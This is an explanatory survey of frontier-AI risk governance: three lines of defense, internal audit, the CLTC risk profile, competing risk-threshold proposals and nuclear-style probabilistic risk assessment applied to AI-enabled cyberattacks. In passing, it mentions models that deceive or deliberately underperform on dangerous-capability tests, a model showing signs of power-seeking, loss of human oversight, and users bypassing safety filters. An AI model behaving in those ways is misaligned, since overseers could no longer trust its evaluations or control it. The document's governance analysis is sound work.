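A company can use all ten techniques and still get a bad result if nobody is responsible for acting on the findings. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) had addressed this problem the previous December with a model that is especially common in banking. In this model, the people who create a risk manage it, specialists help and criticize them, and somebody independent checks both groups.

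In a research laboratory, the first line would be the researchers who lead projects and, above them, the executive in charge of research. They would be responsible for the risks of the models they build. The second line would be the lawyers and a risk team under a chief risk officer. They would help the researchers choose tests, and would also challenge the researchers, for instance by asking why nobody had tested for a particular danger. The third line would be internal audit, which would examine whether the other two lines' work was good enough to catch a serious problem, and would report to the board of directors.

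This would have changed medium-sized laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind more than it would have changed Google or Microsoft. In 2022, these laboratories usually had no dedicated risk team and no internal auditors. The big technology companies generally had both, but these teams worried mainly about risks to the company, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Schuett advised companies not to give second-line duties to their existing safety or ethics teams, which rarely thought of risk management as their job.

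Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, though it spread widely in other industries after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it, rising to 96% at financial institutions.

Critics of the model argue that the first line often earns more by taking risks than by avoiding them, and that the second line can be too close to the first or know too little to challenge it. Having three lines may also give false reassurance, since each can assume that another will catch a mistake. Schuett accepts that these weaknesses are real, but thinks the result depends mostly on how a company applies the model. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

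The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But fraud is a familiar problem with a long record, and it is uncertain how much of this experience carries over to AI.

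### What an internal auditor would do

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) developed the third line in more detail. Many directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of risks. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Schuett cited the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have prevented the crisis.

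An auditor could start with the tests for dangerous abilities. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have reason to want it released. The auditor could check which tests they left out, sit in when they discuss the results, and question convenient interpretations. The auditor could also hire outsiders to try to break the company's security.

Another task would be to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause like the one Anthropic promised would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor who attends the meetings, reads the documents and interviews staff might notice if staff follow the procedures without seriously assessing the safeguards.

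Staff could also bring concerns to the auditor. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Reporting the problem to internal audit is safer than reporting it to the engineer's own managers, because internal audit is outside the research lead's chain of command.

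Schuett names three limitations: audits slow a company down, senior managers can win the auditors over, and the arrangement depends on individual auditors being able to recognise bad practices. The last may be the most serious for AI, because few people know both auditing and frontier models. Most of the paper's argument rests on plausibility, because leading developers did not appear to have such a function to study.

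Gomez, Buick and colleagues later worked out some of the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing decisions is cheaper and the results last longer, but the evidence is less direct, because a company can follow its procedures and still approve a model whose tests missed something.

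Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. They found little evidence that outside checks on developers had extended to company-wide governance by the end of 2025. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but the code doesn't specify whether that person should be an internal auditor.

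### How CLTC filled in the NIST framework

GovAI's papers described what a company could borrow from other industries. CLTC tried to turn similar advice into a list that a compliance team could work through item by item. It based its profile on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its advice under four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (finding the risks), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (deciding what to do). Each function has numbered items, and the profile explains what many of them require from the developer of a large general-purpose model.

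NIST asks organisations to plan their responses to serious risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer should increase the computing power for training in small steps, for instance no more than threefold at a time, and test the model after each step. Testers then have a chance to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

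NIST also asks for a way to switch off a system that behaves badly. A developer can't do that once other people have downloaded the model's weights. CLTC therefore advises any developer that plans to publish weights to offer the model through controlled access first, and to publish them only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. It also recommends that the most capable models get the longest and most thorough tests beforehand.

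Barrett and colleagues chose nine steps as the minimum. A developer should set limits on acceptable risk, identify how people might use and misuse the model, and consider whether it could cause a catastrophe. It should test the model with red teams, reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report them to customers, regulators and others affected. It should track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet, and take on any task for which it has much better information or skills than the companies that build on its model. It should review all of this before each major decision to continue.

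CLTC's instruction to keep track of unmeasurable risks is a sensible addition to what older industries do. A risk matrix requires some estimate of likelihood and severity, so a danger without one can easily be left out. The instruction keeps such dangers on the list, but it doesn't include guidance on how much weight a developer should give them against the benefits of a release.

Version 1.0 of the guidance came out in November 2023. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society had contributed comments or other help. The team had also tried the guidance on four models that were already public: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. It rated how fully each developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if there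 was too little information.

The team used only public information, so the ratings partly reflect how much each company chose to publish. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer would apply the guidance while building a model, not afterwards. The exercise was useful mainly for clarifying what each step means for a real model, and it could not show whether following the steps makes a model safer.

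CLTC planned to update the profile every year, and version 1.1 followed in January 2025. It has more guidance on models that deceive people or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. It also focuses more on the models than on the products that other companies build with them. Separate documents apply the guidance to newer models and compare it with the EU AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

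### Did CLTC influence NIST?

In 2022, before NIST had finished its framework, Barrett and others suggested how it could account for catastrophic risks, as Schuett and colleagues note. The final framework, published in January 2023, recommends that developers safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently.

CLTC's 2022 guidance may have influenced the sentence, but this is unproven without a draft or comment that connects the two. The timing fits, and the sentence suits CLTC's purposes. Barrett and colleagues quote it repeatedly to support their own advice on unacceptable risks. But many people commented on NIST's drafts, and a similar concern in two documents does not show that one came from the other.

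NIST's influence on CLTC's profile is easy to document. The profile follows NIST's numbering and reproduces long extracts from the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework. Version 1.1 also adopts actions from NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI. In *Future Proof?*, a talk given in October 2023, Barrett (2023) described CLTC's project as separate from NIST's working group on generative AI but intended to inform it.

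The profile clearly refers to GovAI's work in one place, where it lists the 2023 expert survey among its resources on reducing risk. The survey therefore contributed to a document written in the form of a standard, which is roughly the route that Schuett and colleagues had described. However, Barrett and Newman had both answered the survey, and CLTC can recommend a practice but has no authority to make it a standard.

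## How did the groups propose to decide how much risk is too much?

CLTC lists setting limits on acceptable risk among its nine minimum steps, but developers still have to choose the limits. Between June 2024 and June 2025, researchers at GovAI, CLTC, SaferAI and the Oxford initiative published four proposals for choosing them. The researchers all wanted the limits set before a company builds a dangerous model, but they disagreed about how much to rely on estimated probabilities that might be badly wrong.

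### GovAI: a limit on harm, applied through tests of ability

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued that risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are easier to use. A risk threshold refers directly to harms people care about, such as deaths or economic damage, and can use the same unit for different dangers. A company that sets one test score for hacking and another for biology may be strict about one danger and lax about the other without noticing, but it would notice if it had to write down expected deaths for both.

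Risk estimates were unreliable because there had been few incidents to learn from and no single organisation had all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about terrorists and about society's weak points.

Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first state a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which sets out step by step how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would make most of its decisions by testing whether a model has reached it. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

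This procedure could make some companies less strict. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less how likely that harm was. A company that ignores likelihood may set a capability threshold lower than the risk warrants, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

They wanted risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. If a model seemed to exceed the risk threshold, the company might have to run more thorough tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The company could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggested was too lax, if the capability was very beneficial or there were good reasons to distrust the estimates. This exception is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it is also a large loophole, because many dangerous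 capabilities are also useful and it is easy to find reasons to distrust an estimate of something that has never happened.

Koessler and colleagues left the choice of risk threshold to others, ideally regulators. Borrowing a threshold from another industry is difficult because regulators have chosen very different ones. British regulators consider the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances unacceptable if its likelihood is above one in 10,000 per year. For accidents with the same death toll at fixed installations and in tunnels, the Swiss limit is one in a billion per year. An AI developer could cite regulatory precedent for either limit, although the Swiss one is 100,000 times stricter.

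Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in ten million for an accident that kills 100, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. For a million deaths, the same formula would give a limit of one in a million billion per year. Without the extra aversion to large accidents, the limit would be 100,000 times looser, but nobody could test an AI model against either figure.

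Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide which harms count and over what period. One year would suit a company's planning, but it would exclude an attack by a terrorist group that needed several years to develop a biological weapon. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if each company counts the models it expects its rivals to release as part of the existing risk, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

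### CLTC: strict limits without precise estimates

CLTC proposed setting cautious limits even when risk estimates were poor. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) called for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They reasoned that a developer who waits for solid evidence about a catastrophe may not get it until the catastrophe happens.

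The team had published a working paper in November 2024 that covered only dangerous abilities that malicious people could exploit. After a workshop in December and further comments, it widened the scope. The final version, from February 2025, covers eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning a loss of human oversight
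- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including child sexual abuse material
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The wider scope includes harms that build up slowly. Raman and colleagues worried that AI systems in important services could, for example, discriminate against large numbers of people without any single event that looked like a disaster. They accepted that such harms do not fit a simple rule for stopping. They thought a strict test of ability could justify halting development or release in the case of weapons, but suggested that restricting some uses of a model or requiring more safeguards might be a better response to misinformation.

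Many of the numbers are still missing. One sample threshold refers to misinformation whose reach grows by "x%", and Raman and colleagues describe their work as a template for others to complete. This limits how developers can use the recommendations, although the team is more specific about how to measure a danger than about where to set the threshold.

One of the paper's three case studies, on CBRN weapons, shows how the principles work together. Under the recommended limit, a model must not be substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources, such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. A developer would start with a benchmark, a standard set of questions that is cheap to run. If the score suggested dangerous knowledge, experts would test the model in depth, using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. In an uplift study, researchers compare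 how well people perform a relevant task with and without the model.

In a hypothetical study, 20% of people without the model produce a workable plan, compared with 28% of people with it, and the limit is an increase of 10 percentage points. The measured increase of 8 points is below the limit, but with a few hundred people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to judge such a result. A developer can compare the measured increase with the limit, in which case this model passes. Or it can compare the upper end of the range with the limit, in which case it has to test more people before it can claim that the model is safe enough.

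Much depends on the word "substantially." Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase as more than a detectable one. If any detectable increase were intolerable, a developer would have a reason to run tests too crude to detect anything. But the definition is vague, since researchers can detect even a tiny increase if they test enough people.

The baseline matters just as much, because if developers compared each new model only with models already available, every release could add a little risk and none would look like a big step. Raman and colleagues therefore object to using existing models as the only baseline, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back. For these models, they suggest a limit of about halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also disregard a model's safety filters when applying some thresholds, because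 users can often bypass or remove the filters.

This caution means that some harmless models would exceed the threshold, though Raman and colleagues do not estimate how many. They acknowledge that a novice who learns how to make a weapon may pose little danger if the materials are impossible to obtain. But they have no reliable estimate of how often that would stop a novice, so they set the threshold as if it might not.

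### SaferAI: a tolerance, two indicators and a halt

In the same month, Campos and colleagues proposed tying the limit more closely to a company's daily decisions. A developer would begin with a risk tolerance, preferably one that gives both the probability and severity of harm in numbers. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer could describe the harmful event in words but would still have to give its probability as a number.

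The developer would then translate the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator (KRI) measures how high a risk is, such as a score on a test of dangerous ability. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, such as the number of conversations per month in which users bypass a model's restrictions. Each indicator has a threshold. If the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet its own. If the developer cannot achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

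The paper illustrates this with a fictional example. The KRI threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The KCI threshold is level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades how well a company protects a model from theft. A company whose model scores 60% has to maintain level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The wording of the limit in the paper is slightly garbled, but this is the natural reading.)

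Campos and colleagues do not give the intermediate figures, so the ones below are imaginary. Suppose that thieves who stole a model with a score of 60% would have a 20% chance of causing the damage. The yearly chance of theft then has to stay below 5%, because 5% of 20% is 1%. If level 3 security keeps the chance of theft at 4%, the risk is 0.8% and the company can continue.

| Score on the cyber test | Chance that thieves cause the damage | Chance of theft per year must stay below | Is level 3 security (4%) enough? |
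|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 20% | Yes |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | Yes |
| 80% | 50% | 2% | No |

This is why any two of the tolerance, the KRI and the KCI determine the third. A company that knows its tolerance and its model's score can work out how much security it needs. A company that knows its tolerance and has level 3 security can work out how capable a model it may build. In this example, it would have to stop before the thieves' chance of success reached 25%, at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. A company that knows its score and its security can work out what risk it is taking. With a score of 80% and level 3 security, it has accepted a 2% chance of the damage each year, even if it has never written down a tolerance.

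Campos and colleagues expect safeguards to be the least flexible of the three in practice. Few safeguards work against the most serious risks, so a company has to stay within its risk tolerance mainly by controlling how capable its models become.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the risk model. If the thieves' chance of success were 60% instead of 20%, the company in the example would be running a 2.4% risk while believing it was within the limit. The example also leaves out misuse by ordinary customers, which would need its own pair of indicators. To connect scores with real harm, Campos and colleagues suggest starting from the harm, for example by asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A test made up of those tasks would be more informative than an ordinary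 benchmark.

Campos and colleagues also expect models to become clearly able to cause serious harm, at which point tests of ability will no longer be reassuring. A developer would then need positive evidence that the model won't cause such harm. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown a method for providing strong evidence of this for large language models.

### Spending a risk budget

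Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget. A company that wants to focus on coding could allot more of its total risk to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. It would consult experts and consider the expected benefits of each ability when dividing the budget. This is more flexible than a fixed limit for each danger, but the people harmed by a cyberattack may not be the ones who benefit from better code.

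Companies would also have to share a limit on total risk. If ten developers each kept the chance of a disaster to 1% per year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% per year. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, but they do not explain how to divide it among developers. British aviation regulators once divided a total allowance among an assumed hundred failure conditions, and somebody would similarly have to divide the total for AI among companies.

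### Why most of the work should come before training

A developer can do most of this work before the final training run, the long and expensive process that produces the model. It can state its tolerance, model the risks, and set the thresholds. It can also use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, to predict which thresholds the model will cross. It would still have to measure the KRIs during and after training, and have red teams look for dangers that the risk models missed.

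Campos and colleagues give two reasons for starting early. Strong security can take a long time to build, so a company that waits for a worrying test result may be unable to respond quickly. A company that sets its requirements shortly before a release will also be under commercial pressure to relax them.

Early predictions can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model that can read very long documents may help with a biological weapon by using information that a user gives it, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A developer that had considered only what the model learned in training would have to revise its risk model.

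### Oxford: bands of expected harm

By June 2025, people from several of the groups were working towards a common format. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reported on a meeting that the Oxford initiative had held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its 15 authors include three people from SaferAI, Trager, and Jonas Schuett of GovAI.

A risk tier is a band of expected harm with safeguards assigned in advance. There might be four tiers, from acceptable to unacceptable. In one of the memo's examples, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% makes both unacceptable. A company could move a model into a lower tier by adding safeguards, but it should not release the model if no safeguards reduced the risk enough.

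Caputo and colleagues prefer to define risk tiers by numerical estimates of likelihood and severity. When such estimates aren't possible, they recommend that a company choose a few representative scenarios. The top tier would correspond to a scenario that fully comes true, and lower tiers to partial signs of it. The company should base its tiers on capabilities alone only if scenarios also fail. This seems to differ only partly from GovAI's advice to decide mainly by capability thresholds, because Caputo and colleagues still expect capability tests to be the starting point for assessing risk.

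They consider cybersecurity a good place to start quantifying risk. Specialists already know roughly how common attacks are without advanced AI, and organisations already report many incidents. AI will also probably help attackers break into weak systems before it helps them break into strong ones, so smaller harms should provide some warning of larger ones. Damage to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information is much harder to quantify.

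Because measurements will always be uncertain, each boundary would have a safety buffer, so that a borderline model is not put in the lower tier by mistake. The buffer would be larger where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is severe. A company would also have to classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release. A released model could move to a higher tier if someone found a new way around its safeguards, even though the model had not changed. Caputo and colleagues add that predictions from scaling laws have become less reliable for models that improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

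Caputo and colleagues leave open who should choose the safeguards for each tier. If companies choose, they can pick whichever combination reduces the risk enough at the lowest cost, and they have a reason to invent better safeguards. If a regulator chooses, companies lose that flexibility, but the regulator does not have to trust the companies' estimates of how well each safeguard works. They think some protections, such as security against theft of a model's weights, might be worth requiring at any cost. They would leave the question of how much risk society should accept to governments and public deliberation.

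### Where the proposals conflict

The four proposals differ most over what to do when estimates are poor and over how to treat a model's benefits.

| Proposal | What a company mainly decides by | If the risk is hard to estimate | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues (GovAI) | Capability thresholds set with the help of risk thresholds | Treat the estimate as one consideration among several | Weigh them when setting the limit |
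| Raman and colleagues (CLTC) | Cautious thresholds based on several kinds of evidence | Err on the side of safety | No benefit justifies an intolerable risk |
| Campos and colleagues (SaferAI) | Paired KRI and KCI thresholds | Describe the severity in words, but keep a numerical probability | Use them to divide the risk budget |
| Caputo and colleagues (Oxford) | Tiers of expected harm | Use scenarios, then abilities | Leave them out until researchers can measure them better |

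The disagreement about benefits is partly about when to weigh them. A regulator could weigh the benefits of AI when setting a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and then refuse any exceptions, as Raman and colleagues want. Raman and colleagues also accept that regulators should weigh benefits against risks that are substantial but not yet intolerable. The Oxford memo's practical objection to weighing benefits is that it is very hard to predict whether a particular model will help to cure cancer, and harder still to compare that with the expected deaths from a terrorist attack.

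The disagreement about poor estimates is deeper, because it determines who has to prove what. Under GovAI's approach, a company with good reasons to doubt a worrying estimate can continue despite it, whereas under CLTC's, doubt about the estimate is itself a reason for caution.

### What experts and the industry thought

GovAI, the OECD and the Oxford initiative surveyed experts on these questions in September and October 2024, after GovAI had published its proposal but before the other proposals were complete. Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the results in August 2025 in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They had invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, although fewer than 120 answered the later questions. Participants rated 98 statements on the same scale of agreement as in GovAI's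 2023 survey, from −2 to 2.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people affected (1.08).

Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (an average of 1.22), but were less enthusiastic about GovAI's main recommendation, using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). The average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release. This statement was not among the five that divided respondents most, so many of them were probably undecided. They were more willing to support pausing work because of a dangerous ability. The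 average was 0.83 for pausing when a company cannot provide adequate safeguards for an ability above its threshold, and 1.27 for pausing at a red line, which the survey defined as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

Respondents from the private sector were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly favoured it (0.70). The private-sector group had only about 25 people, who may not all have worked for AI developers. With 98 statements to compare, a few gaps this large could also arise by chance. Schuett and colleagues add that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so their questions may have implied that thresholds were suitable.

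The industry's position on capability thresholds was close to GovAI's. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes them as an "effective compromise". The forum considers limits on computing power easy to check but only loosely related to danger, and risk thresholds closely related to danger but hard to apply for now. It cites Koessler and colleagues for its definition of risk thresholds, which shows GovAI's influence on its vocabulary. But developers were already using capability thresholds before GovAI's paper, and the forum did not adopt the paper's first recommendation, that companies define risk thresholds straight away.

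### Is a limit useful if nobody can measure the risk?

A limit of 1% per year seems meaningless if nobody can tell whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 10%. One participant in a public consultation that accompanied the survey complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." A limit could even do harm, because it gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and a precise figure can make a guess look scientific. Survey respondents tended to agree that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold, with an average score of 1.44.

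Koessler and colleagues reply, much like Campos and colleagues, that companies already set such limits implicitly. They also suggest ways to make an estimate harder to manipulate. A company could divide its estimate for a biological attack into steps, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and assign each step to different people so that nobody controls the overall result. Regulators could also require outside assessors or make their own estimates. These measures would reduce deliberate bias but would do less to prevent errors that all the assessors share.

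An uncertain estimate is sometimes enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1% per year, it is below a limit of 1%. If the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the company needs a rule for whether to proceed. CLTC's margins of safety and Oxford's buffers are rules of this kind, and both would make a company hold back more often. SaferAI's rule is potentially the strictest, because a company has to halt if its safeguards do not keep the risk within its tolerance. But Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that safeguards do this. A company required to demonstrate it might have to stop at the first serious KRI threshold. If a rough estimate is enough, the decision depends heavily on who makes the estimate.

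Capability thresholds do not avoid the problem either, because a company that relies on a test score still has to decide how much danger the score represents. Survey respondents agreed almost equally that poor methods for estimating risk make it difficult to use risk thresholds (1.23) and that the limitations of current tests make it difficult to use capability thresholds (1.21). This does not prove that the two difficulties are equally large.

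In its 2025 recommendations, CLTC was wary of estimating the likelihood of rare catastrophes, because it thought the estimates might span a very broad range. It has since favoured numbers more clearly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They criticise many existing thresholds for relying only on tests of ability or on narrow scenarios. To measure risk, they propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that researchers can update as they learn more. They try the method on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

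The risk from phishing is easier to estimate because phishing happens constantly and leaves plenty of evidence. Data on AI-assisted hacking is also accumulating. Jackson and colleagues cite a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. Researchers can use such incidents to check their estimates of common, smaller harms. They have no comparable incidents for an engineered pandemic, so they will have to rely much more on expert judgment about each step.

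## Can the risk from an AI model be calculated the way nuclear engineers calculate theirs?

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown by breaking it into smaller events, estimating how likely each one was, and combining the results. They could not calculate the risk from past meltdowns because none of the large water-cooled reactors then entering service had melted down. Several AI risk groups now want to use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), to judge AI models.

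### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry commonly defines risk as a set of triplets, a definition that also appears in the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). Each triplet consists of something that could go wrong, its likelihood and its consequences. The difficulty is estimating the likelihood of a failure that has never happened.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. These are the two techniques missing from the list in GovAI's 2023 review.

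An event tree for a reactor might start with a cooling pipe that breaks once in 1,000 years. (All figures here are imaginary.) The core stays safe if the emergency cooling works and melts if it doesn't. Engineers rarely see emergency cooling fail, so they use a fault tree to trace that failure back to parts they know more about. In a simple plant, the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power goes out. Each pump fails one time in 20, so both fail together one time in 400. The power fails three times in 400. The cooling therefore fails one time in 100, so with a pipe break every 1,000 years, the core melts once every 100,000 years.

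The multiplication is only correct if the pumps fail independently. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once. If both pumps rely on cables that one fire can destroy, the chance of losing both may be far higher than one in 400, and an engineer who overlooks the shared cables will underestimate the risk.

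The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also changed what engineers worried about. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, but the trees suggested that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk.

Critics attacked the study's numbers, and in 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised its method but concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. The study might have led people to expect this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, and regulators took much more interest in PRA afterwards.

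In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Two years later the NRC asked operators to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all of them used PRA. In 1995 the NRC decided to use PRA throughout its work, as far as the data and methods allowed. But it kept its older engineering rules, so a plant still needs several layers of protection even if a calculation suggests that fewer would be enough. PRA also spread to human spaceflight. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a study by NASA and the US offshore energy regulator, BSEE, explored its use for offshore oil and gas.

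### The same arithmetic for an AI model

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose groups of criminals make ten attempts a year at a very destructive attack. Each group has to form a workable plan, get what it needs without being caught, solve a hard technical problem, and carry out the attack. The chances of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying them gives 0.002, or one success in 500 attempts. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2% a year.

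Now a developer releases a model that doubles the chance of solving the technical problem, which also doubles the total risk. If society's risk tolerance is 3% a year, the developer needs a safeguard that keeps the chance of solving the technical problem at 0.3.

| Situation | Chance of solving the technical problem | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success a year |
|---|---|---|---|
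| No AI | 0.2 | 0.002 | About 2% |
| AI without a safeguard | 0.4 | 0.004 | About 4% |
| AI with a safeguard | 0.3 | 0.003 | About 3% |

This is much more useful to the developer than a promise to reduce "meaningful" help to criminals, because the safeguard has to remove half of the help the model adds, and a test can check whether it does. The chain also shows where other people could act. If police halved criminals' chance of getting the materials, that would cancel out the model's whole contribution.

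The answer changes a lot if the chain leaves something out. If the model also leads more groups to try, raising the number of attempts to 20 a year, the technical step has to stay at 0.15. That is lower than it was without any AI, so the developer could not achieve it just by making the model refuse to help with the technical problem. Somebody would also have to reduce the number of attempts or make another step harder.

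The Browns Ferry problem also arises here, because the steps may not be independent. The 0.4 chance of getting the materials has to apply to groups that already have a workable plan. If it is an average over all groups, and only competent groups pass either step, then the 40% of groups that get the materials are all among the 50% with a plan, and the right figure is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The yearly risk without AI would then be about 4%.

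### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI applied this approach to real types of cyberattack in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cybercrime and espionage, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to operations by the most capable states. They chose attacks that had been common or that they expected AI to help with, and left out unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid.

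Each risk model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year from four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. An attacker has to succeed at every step.

The team first estimated the risk without AI. It used reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The data were incomplete because victims often keep attacks secret and attackers seldom reveal how many of their attempts failed.

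To add AI, the team had to connect test scores with real-world effects. It used two tests of 40 tasks each: Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each test. Experts then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. A developer can then use a future model's score, which SaferAI calls a key risk indicator, to look up the model's risk.

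The team had trouble finding experts, and only nine of the 43 it approached took part. They worked on just one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies, where the attacker locks a company's files until it pays. That model alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for each. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

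For the other eight models, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. The team had both human and simulated estimates for the ransomware model, so it could compare them. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences. If three estimates are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk from AI were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

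The human experts were not a very reliable standard either. An expert who disagrees with the group has reason to give a wide range, but the experts varied greatly in how wide they made theirs. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the latter. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

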